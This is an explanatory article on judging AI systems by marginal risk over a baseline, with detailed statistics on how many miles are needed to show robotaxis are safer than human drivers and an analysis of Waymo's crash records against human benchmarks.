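# Judging AI systems by the risk they add over a human or non-AI baseline

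## What does it mean to judge an AI system by the risk it adds?

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds compared with what would have happened without it. Absolute risk, the alternative measure, is all the harm expected from a system, without subtracting a baseline. Nuclear energy and transport used marginal risk before AI companies did, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Developers and regulators can use it to help decide how much testing an AI system needs, which safeguards it must have, and whether people may use it.

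A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, will sometimes injure people, and its absolute risk counts all of those injuries. If it takes over trips from human drivers and injures fewer people than they would have, its marginal risk is negative, which means it makes the streets safer even though it still injures people. A regulator who looks at absolute risk may refuse a permit that a regulator who looks at marginal risk would grant.

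### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the risk ratio

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, does this by defining risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the size of each harmful outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths in a year comes to five expected deaths, the same as five certain deaths.

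Some regulators do not treat those two cases as equal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Expected harm is a convenient summary, but it leaves out the extra weight that many people give to large accidents.

Marginal risk needs two such figures. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, give the formula:

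marginal risk = R_new − R_baseline

Here R_new is the risk with the new system and R_baseline is the risk in the situation chosen for comparison, which evaluators call the baseline. A positive result means the new system adds risk, and a negative one means it reduces risk. Chen and colleagues treat R as a set of risks, including reliability, security, fairness and privacy, so a system can be better than the baseline on one and worse on another. They would rank one system above another only if it is no worse on every dimension measured and better on at least one. If neither system meets that test, they call the two incomparable.

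Marginal risk is the rate of an outcome with the system minus its rate under the baseline, while the risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. A ratio of 0.5 means half as many crashes per mile or half as many errors per decision. A ratio is easy to grasp but can mislead badly, because it doesn't show how large the risks are. The medical statistics guide *What's the Risk* compares a study in which the two groups face risks of 0.2% and 0.1% with one in which they face risks of 90% and 45%. The ratio is 2 in both, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They want developers to state the added risk as an amount, not as a percentage of the baseline. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles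 in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials recommend presenting relative and absolute measures together.

Expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure, the amount of activity over which harm can occur, such as miles driven, decisions made or users served. Even industries with strict numerical limits often state them per unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 100 million hours a year would have, on average, one such failure a decade. If the fleet doubled its flying hours, it would average two a decade and still be within the limit.

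### Three kinds of comparison

The subtraction means different things depending on how an AI system enters the world.

When AI replaces an existing process, as when a robotaxi takes over from a driver, it also removes the risk of that process. Chen and colleagues give the example of an organisation where two people independently score each application, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point on a five-point scale. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two people with an AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports this kind of comparison on 200 synthetic tender evaluation cases. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with one human and one AI than with two humans, a marginal risk just below zero. If that rate counts whole cases, the gap is smaller than a single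 case, so it is better read as no detectable difference than as an improvement. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, since two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

AI can also help a person do something. Evaluators call the improvement in the person's performance uplift, and they estimate it by comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction typically compare a model's output with what an internet search would provide. In these cases, the AI adds to what a person who might do harm could already do with a search engine, and it replaces neither the person nor the search engine. To estimate risk from uplift, an analyst also has to know how many people would attempt the harm and how much harm a success would do.

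The third kind of comparison is between a new AI model and the models people can already use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this case in its definition of marginal risk, which is the extent to which a model's release increases risk beyond that already posed by "existing models or other technologies". This comparison matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are easy to obtain elsewhere, but it also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

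That reasoning fits some harms better than others. A would-be attacker may need only one capable model, so a second one might change little. But Williams and colleagues observe that accidental harms like those from bad health advice are likely to grow with the number of users. A second chatbot with the same flaw therefore adds harm if it reaches new people, even if it has no new capabilities.

A few risks do not exist without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no baseline without AI. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than those it creates. When the baseline is zero, marginal and absolute risk are equal, at least for the first system to pose the danger.

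### What to compare with

Settling the kind of comparison still leaves the baseline open. The main candidates are these:

- The average human at the same task. For driving, that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.
- A careful and competent human. This is a stricter test, since it asks what a person ought to achieve and leaves out the worst performers.
- The best available alternative. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulators, who compared nuclear power with coal as the competing way to generate electricity.
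- No service at all. This is the natural baseline where nobody did the work before, or where people could simply go without it.
- The world of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, because it leaves out modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and so it moves as companies release new ones.
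- The company's own previous model, which suits the question of whether an upgrade has made things worse.
- A competitor's model.

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on the same system. In an invented example, average drivers injure ten people per million trips, careful drivers five, buses one, and a robotaxi seven. Compared with average drivers, the robotaxi prevents three injuries per million trips. It adds two compared with careful drivers and six compared with buses. If its passengers would otherwise have stayed safely at home, it adds all seven.

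According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries avoid much of this difficulty by judging systems against preset criteria and a stable baseline. Developers of the most advanced AI have no shared baseline. Some compare a model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, and some with other models, their own or a rival's.

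### Half the error rate, five times the errors

The risk an AI system adds depends on both exposure and the baseline. Suppose people in an office make 1,000 decisions a year and get 2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. An AI system then replaces them. Because the system is cheap and fast, the office now makes 10,000 decisions a year, and the system gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100 errors.

The risk ratio is 0.5, so by that measure the AI is twice as safe. But total errors have risen fivefold, because the total changes by the risk ratio times the growth in exposure, and 0.5 × 10 = 5. A system that halves the error rate lowers total errors only if people use it for fewer than twice as many decisions as before.

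Whether the office has done harm depends on what happened to the other 9,000 cases before the office used the AI, even if nobody handled them. The table counts harm from neglect the same as harm from a wrong decision.

| What happened to the other 9,000 cases before | Harms before | Harms with the AI | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody decided them, and no harm followed | 20 | 100 | +80 |
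| A simple rule decided them, with 0.5% errors | 65 | 100 | +35 |
| Other people decided them, with 2% errors | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Nobody decided them, and 5% came to harm | 470 | 100 | −370 |

The AI reduces harm overall if the old treatment of those 9,000 cases caused more than 80 harms, or about 0.9%, and adds to it if the old treatment caused fewer. If the cases are photographs of moles, one that nobody examined may be a missed cancer, and the AI could prevent a great deal of suffering. But if they are cases of suspected fraud, leaving one unopened meant that no innocent person was accused, so most of the AI's errors are wrongs that would not otherwise have occurred.

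The total also doesn't show whom the errors affect. If the AI is equally accurate on all the cases, it makes 10 errors among the original 1,000, where people made 20, so that group is better off under any of the four assumptions. The other 90 errors affect people whom the office previously left alone or somebody else dealt with. An evaluator who tests the AI only on the original 1,000 cases will measure the risk ratio correctly but won't find out how the AI affects those other people.

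### Why evaluators favour the difference

Measuring absolute risk avoids the need for a baseline, but nobody knows how to estimate it well for the gravest harms. Williams and colleagues give the usual reasons: catastrophes are rare, they depend on context, and little empirical evidence bears on them. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical rates of component failure. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes risk estimates for advanced AI as more qualitative and notes that any numbers often come from consulting experts.

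A change in risk can be easier to estimate than the total risk because some of the unknowns cancel out. The yearly risk of some kind of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Researchers may have no idea how many attempts there will be or how much harm a success would do, but they can still give a harmless stand-in task to two groups of people, one with the AI and one without, and compare their success rates. If the AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, it doubles the risk, whatever the other two numbers are.

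This advantage has limits. The experiment gives only the direction and ratio of the change in risk, and doubling a tiny risk adds much less than doubling a large one. To state the added risk as an amount, the analyst still needs the number of attempts and the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore estimates the baseline first, from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then works out what AI adds. The number of attempts and the harm also cancel out of the comparison only if AI doesn't change them. If easier attacks lead more people to try, the number of attempts rises too, and a comparison of success rates won't include that increase.

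In ordinary workplaces, the obstacle is that nobody knows how often the existing process goes wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that some outcomes can't be observed, such as what a detained defendant would have done on bail, and that others emerge years later, such as fraud by an approved supplier. They therefore accept the existing process as tolerable and ask only whether the AI is riskier. This makes the comparison practicable, but it is a large assumption since, as they acknowledge, people usually accept such processes because no major failure has occurred or because nothing better exists.

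### Which measure should duties follow?

How to measure risk is partly a technical question. What to require of the people who build and deploy AI is a separate one, and total risk and added risk can lead to different answers. A rule based only on total risk could keep a robotaxi off the road because it injures people, even if the human drivers who would make those trips instead injure more. A rule based only on added risk could approve a long series of AI models, each slightly riskier than the last, until the total risk was intolerable, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Some developers already report both measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own marginal contribution is small. But acknowledging a risk is a lighter duty than reducing it. The harder question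 is whether the duties to test a system, build safeguards into it, and obtain permission before deploying it should depend on the risk it adds, its total risk, or both.

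## How many miles show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

A robotaxi reduces risk if it injures and kills fewer people per mile than the drivers it replaces. This is hard to check for deaths, because human drivers cause so few per mile. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, a single car driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would average one death about every 420 years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safer.

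### The rule of three

The simplest model of rare events such as fatal crashes is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile and drives n miles, it will have λn deaths on average, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

For no deaths at all, this reduces to e^(−λn).

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Nobody knows its true rate, but a high rate would have made such a clean run unlikely. The analyst therefore looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

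e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives some number of miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about three divided by that number, which statisticians call the rule of three. The fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to bring this bound down to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reach the same figure with a slightly different formula that treats every mile as a separate trial. They calculate that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

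The 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safer than people. The choice of 95% is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

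### What happens after a death

Even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, if only because another driver hits one of its cars. When there have been deaths, the analyst adds up the probabilities of every count from zero to the number observed and finds the value of λn at which the total falls to 5%. For one death, the equation is e^(−λn) × (1 + λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = 4.74 and a requirement of 435 million miles.

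| Deaths in the fleet's record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

Each of these deaths adds between 130 and 160 million miles to the distance a fleet must drive to pass. A fleet no safer than human drivers would average a death every 92 million miles, so the required distance would usually grow faster than the distance it had driven. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average a death every 459 million miles and would eventually pass. But it would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a regulator who required this would fail it almost half the time.

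### Why some estimates run to billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock also give much larger figures, which come from different tests. One test estimates the death rate precisely, whatever it turns out to be. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is 1.96/√x. A margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 100 cars 400 years.

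Proving even a modest improvement over human drivers takes billions of miles. Suppose driverless cars are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of passing a statistical test for a death rate significantly below the human one. Raising that chance, called the power of the test, to 80% would take just over 11 billion miles.

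The 275-million-mile figure is much smaller than the 11-billion-mile one because it assumes no deaths. A fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles and have a 9% chance of none. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's figure rises to 215 billion miles. Large improvements take far fewer miles to confirm. By the Poisson formula, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing within 578 million miles.

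A regulator could also set an easier test, non-inferiority, which Kalra and Paddock mention. It requires showing that the cars are worse than human drivers by no more than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin were 20% and the cars were actually 20% safer, their formula would give about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the 11 billion. But a fleet could pass this test while being slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

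### Why commoner outcomes settle sooner

All of these tests depend on the number of events, and miles matter only because they produce events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a comparison of injuries needs about a seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock give these examples:

| Test, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
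| No events, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, publishes a benchmark for human drivers in its cities. It works out to about one crash with a serious or fatal injury every 4.7 million miles. Driving three times that distance, or about 14 million miles, without such a crash would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is below the benchmark.

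### What Waymo's 271 million miles can show about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 19 times the 14 million miles needed to show a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. The fleet has had a few such crashes, but Waymo puts their rate 95% below the human benchmark, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large over that distance.

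For deaths, the total falls just short of the minimum even for a perfect record, and the record isn't perfect. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of crash records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026:

- In January 2025, a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision in San Francisco. Initial reports did not blame the Waymo.
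- In September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn in Tempe, Arizona. A second vehicle then hit the rider.
- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo. According to Waymo, its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour when it touched him.

Reyes finds no proof in the records that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. The first two happened in the period covered by the 271 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and two or fewer 43% of the time. Two fatal crashes are therefore consistent with a fleet no safer than human drivers, but also with one that is much safer. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about a twelfth of the human rate to 2.4 times it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant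 result on deaths.

Two fatal crashes in this distance make some death rates unlikely. A fleet with more than about twice the national death rate would probably have had more than two. A fleet with a death rate 95% below the national one would have had only about a 1% chance of two. Two crashes are too few to support a firm estimate, but they are a good reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious injuries have.

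Leaving out crashes that the Waymo did not cause would give the fleet a perfect record, but it would still be about 4 million miles short of 275 million. For a fair comparison, the analyst would also have to remove deaths caused by somebody else's mistake from the human rate. If that halved the human rate, the requirement would double to 550 million miles. The distinction between all crashes and at-fault crashes matters in practice, because police blamed the Waymo in only 13% of the 71 police-documented Arizona crashes that local reporters reviewed, according to figures relayed by Boing Boing (2025).

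The units also differ, because the national figure counts people killed, while a company's record counts crashes involving its vehicles. Waymo points out that the 5.9 million crashes US police reported in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. A crash between two human drivers appears once in a count of crashes but twice in a count of crashed vehicles. A human benchmark for vehicles in fatal crashes would therefore probably be higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need fewer miles to show that it is safer.

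Waymo is adding miles quickly. It reported just over 220 million through March 2026, so its fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. But the Dallas crash raises the number of miles needed to 711 million. At the same pace, and with no more deaths, Waymo would reach that total in about 2028, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. She concludes that widespread deployment "will be the true test". However, the public carries the risk while the evidence builds up.

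None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars have driven. According to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, other operators publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to.

### When the miles are not alike

The Poisson calculation treats all miles as interchangeable, but in practice they are not, most obviously because companies keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to building structured safety arguments, holds that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software did the driving. Suppose a fleet has gone 275 million miles without a death, but only the last 20 million were on the current version. From those 20 million miles alone, we can conclude only that the new version's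 death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly 14 times the human rate.

Waymo pools data from all its software versions. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics and that researchers commonly pool data when they study other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but the pooled data is much weaker evidence about the safety of a new version. For that, Waymo relies on a separate review before each release.

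Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo test data on disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system. They found that these models could help in planning tests. But improvement across past versions does not guarantee that the next update will be better, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that every version still needs some testing on the road.

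Crash risk also varies with roads and weather. The arithmetic largely holds, because counts from safe and dangerous roads still follow a Poisson distribution when added together, as long as the events are independent. But the result may not apply to a different mix of conditions. On Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a fleet could lower its overall rate by moving cars to Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for where its cars drive, but its comparison leaves out freeways and its cities get almost no snow, so more miles under the same conditions won't show how the cars handle a freeway in a blizzard.

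Clustering is more serious because it breaks the assumption that events are independent. Thousands of cars running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day, unlike human drivers. Suppose deaths still averaged 1.09 per 100 million miles but always came in threes, because each flaw killed three people before engineers fixed it. A group of three deaths would then occur once every 275 million miles on average. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a death, compared with 5% if deaths were independent. The death-free distance needed for 95% confidence would triple to about 825 million miles.

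Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this problem with two unknown numbers: the chance that a run of the software fails, and the chance that it fails if the previous run did. The two are equal if failures are independent, and the second is larger if failures cluster. Failures can cluster even without a software flaw. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that a single crash in November 2026 involved two Waymo cars. A count of crashed vehicles would record that crash as two events, although they were not independent.

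The human benchmark also changes over time, so a driverless car that is safer than today's average driver may not be safer than the average driver in ten years. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. At the 1994 rate, 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that a driverless car was at least as safe as a human driver.

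### The older limits on testing software

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years if only one system were tested. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate.

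They also rejected the idea of avoiding the problem by having several independently written programs vote, so that the system fails only when most of them fail together. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates gives a tiny number, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. Programmers can make similar mistakes on the same hard cases, and checking for very rare joint failures would take about as much testing as the voting system was supposed to save.

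Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an analyst starts with no useful information about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. By the same reasoning, a fleet of driverless cars that had gone 275 million miles without a death, with no other evidence of its safety, would have a roughly 50% chance of a death in the next 275 million.

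Driverless cars face a less extreme version of this problem. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 270 per billion hours of driving, so the standard is about 270 times looser than for aircraft systems. Within years, a large fleet can drive enough hours on the road to show that it meets this standard, but the public is exposed to the cars before then. Each major software change also raises the question again.

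### Combining road miles with earlier evidence

The calculations so far leave out everything engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates it as the cars drive more miles. But somebody who wants the cars to pass can choose an optimistic prior, or choose one for mathematical convenience without noticing that it is optimistic.

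*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) answers Kalra and Paddock with a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which is meant to reduce this danger. The analyst commits only to a limited claim, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is below some engineering target, instead of specifying a complete prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that claim is least favourable to the cars.

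Call the confidence in the target θ, the target rate ε and the human rate p. If the fleet has driven n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above the human rate, where a dangerous fleet would be hardest to detect. The analyst's confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people is then

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

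Suppose the target is a hundredth of the human death rate. An analyst who starts with 90% confidence that the cars meet this target needs 69 million death-free miles to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure. One who starts at 10% needs 476 million, so the method can also require more miles than the classical calculation.

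A death is about a hundred times more likely over a given short distance if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers than if they meet the target. For the analyst who started at 90% confidence, one death therefore raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to at least 496 million, more than the 435 million needed under the classical method. Very strong prior confidence greatly reduces the driving needed as long as there are no deaths, but it makes a death correspondingly harder to explain.

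The prior must also concern the same outcome as the record. Waymo's record includes crashes in which someone else drives into the car. Engineers may have good reason to think that their software will almost never cause a death, but they have much less reason to think that nobody will ever drive a motorcycle into the car. A target of a hundredth of the human rate may therefore be sensible for deaths the software causes but far too optimistic for all fatal crashes involving the car.

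Whether the method helps therefore depends on where the initial confidence comes from. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. This is evidence that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that kill people now. But a set of human crashes can't include the kinds that only a driverless car would have, and an analyst has to allow for those before claiming 90% confidence.

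## What do the records of driverless cars show against human drivers?

Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers, but injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to compare now. Waymo's own researchers have done much of this work. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human rates based on state crash and mileage records. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers eleven types of crash and was published in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an independent analysis of the crash reports that companies file with the US government, notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

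### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo uses the same methods on a public data hub, which now covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. For each outcome, the company gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the crash counts. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the reduction is 94.8%, or 55 crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance (55 ÷ 0.948), compared with three for Waymo's cars.

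| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The city figures also imply a total of three serious crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. An update from Waymo (2026), with data to March, reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction, which again implies three. The fleet therefore seems to have had no serious crashes in the next 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about eight.

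The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, with a 2.5% probability in each tail. For the three serious crashes, the limits are 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing both by 58 gives a Waymo rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate.

This calculation treats the 58 as exact. Chance adds little error to it, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but more miles would not reduce any error in how Waymo built the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before the interval included no difference, so the direction of the result is much more secure than the exact figure of 95%.

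The count of three may also be too low. Waymo requests a police report only if its own filing to the government listed the worst injury as "serious" or "fatality", and it counts the crash only if the police also recorded a serious or fatal injury. The human benchmark counts crashes by the police record alone. Waymo's count would therefore omit a crash that it filed as "moderate" but the police graded as serious. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Three missing crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

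There is slight evidence that Waymo's count of three serious or fatal crashes may be missing some serious-injury crashes. Waymo's definition covers the two fatal crashes in this period, in San Francisco and Tempe, so they are probably two of the three. That would leave only one non-fatal crash, which is an odd ratio because deaths are a small part of this category among human drivers. The national rate is about 1 death per 100 million miles, while the benchmark for serious or fatal crashes is 21 per 100 million miles. The ratio could be due to chance, or Waymo's cars could be good at avoiding serious crashes except for freak ones that other drivers cause. Incomplete counting of serious injuries could also produce it.

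Crashes that deploy an airbag can be counted without judging injuries, and there are enough of them to look for a trend. Waymo's first 71.1 million miles included 34 such crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. The 200 million miles since then included about 46, or 0.23 per million, while the human benchmark has hardly changed. New cities or changes in method may explain some of the drop, but these figures give no reason to think newer software performs worse than the pooled record suggests.

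### How researchers build the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road. Nationally, that method gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, while counting each collision once would give 1.9.

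Waymo next adjusts for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. This raises the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers from about 696 to 1,024. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no comparable estimate for them. If people also fail to report some of those, the true human rate is higher than the benchmark.

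Waymo also weights the human rate by where in each city its own cars drive. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't weight by time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

The human crash rate is an average over everyone driving on those roads, and Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to work out a separate rate for sober, attentive drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analyzed liability claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was 90%, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

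The Waymo and human figures both include crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo's record depends partly on how other people drive around its cars. Of the fleet's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, only 48% fewer than would be expected with human drivers. The fleet had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404.

A robotaxi could also cause a crash without touching anyone, for instance by stopping suddenly so that two other cars collide. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police databases don't list vehicles that made no contact. The same exclusion applies to human drivers, but if robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do, the comparison won't show it.

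The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers after the fact. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a study following the checklist should match its crash outcomes to its measure of exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions, including the conditions the system is designed to handle.

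The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

Waymo publishes an assessment of its own methods against the checklist. That makes its choices easier to inspect, but it isn't outside validation, because the checklist's lead author, Scanlon, also led the study that supplies Waymo's benchmarks. A checklist also can't replace data that nobody has collected, such as human mileage by hour of the day.

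### What the insurance institute found

In July 2026, researchers at the insurer-funded institute IIHS published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison that used a different method. It drew on the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even very minor incidents. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

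The three researchers had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded any that were not on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736 with usable descriptions. All three judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. Two of them had to agree, and all three discussed any cases still in dispute.

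Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed, even counting the "maybe" cases. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in that period, while human drivers covered about 222 billion in the same places. TechSpot reports resulting rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

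The comparison depends almost entirely on which crashes are counted. In the group that includes driverless Waymos, between 17% and 19% of the filed crashes passed the test, so the fleet must have filed roughly 350 in all, or 7 per million miles. Comparing all of those with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo's cars appear to crash about 70% more often than people do.

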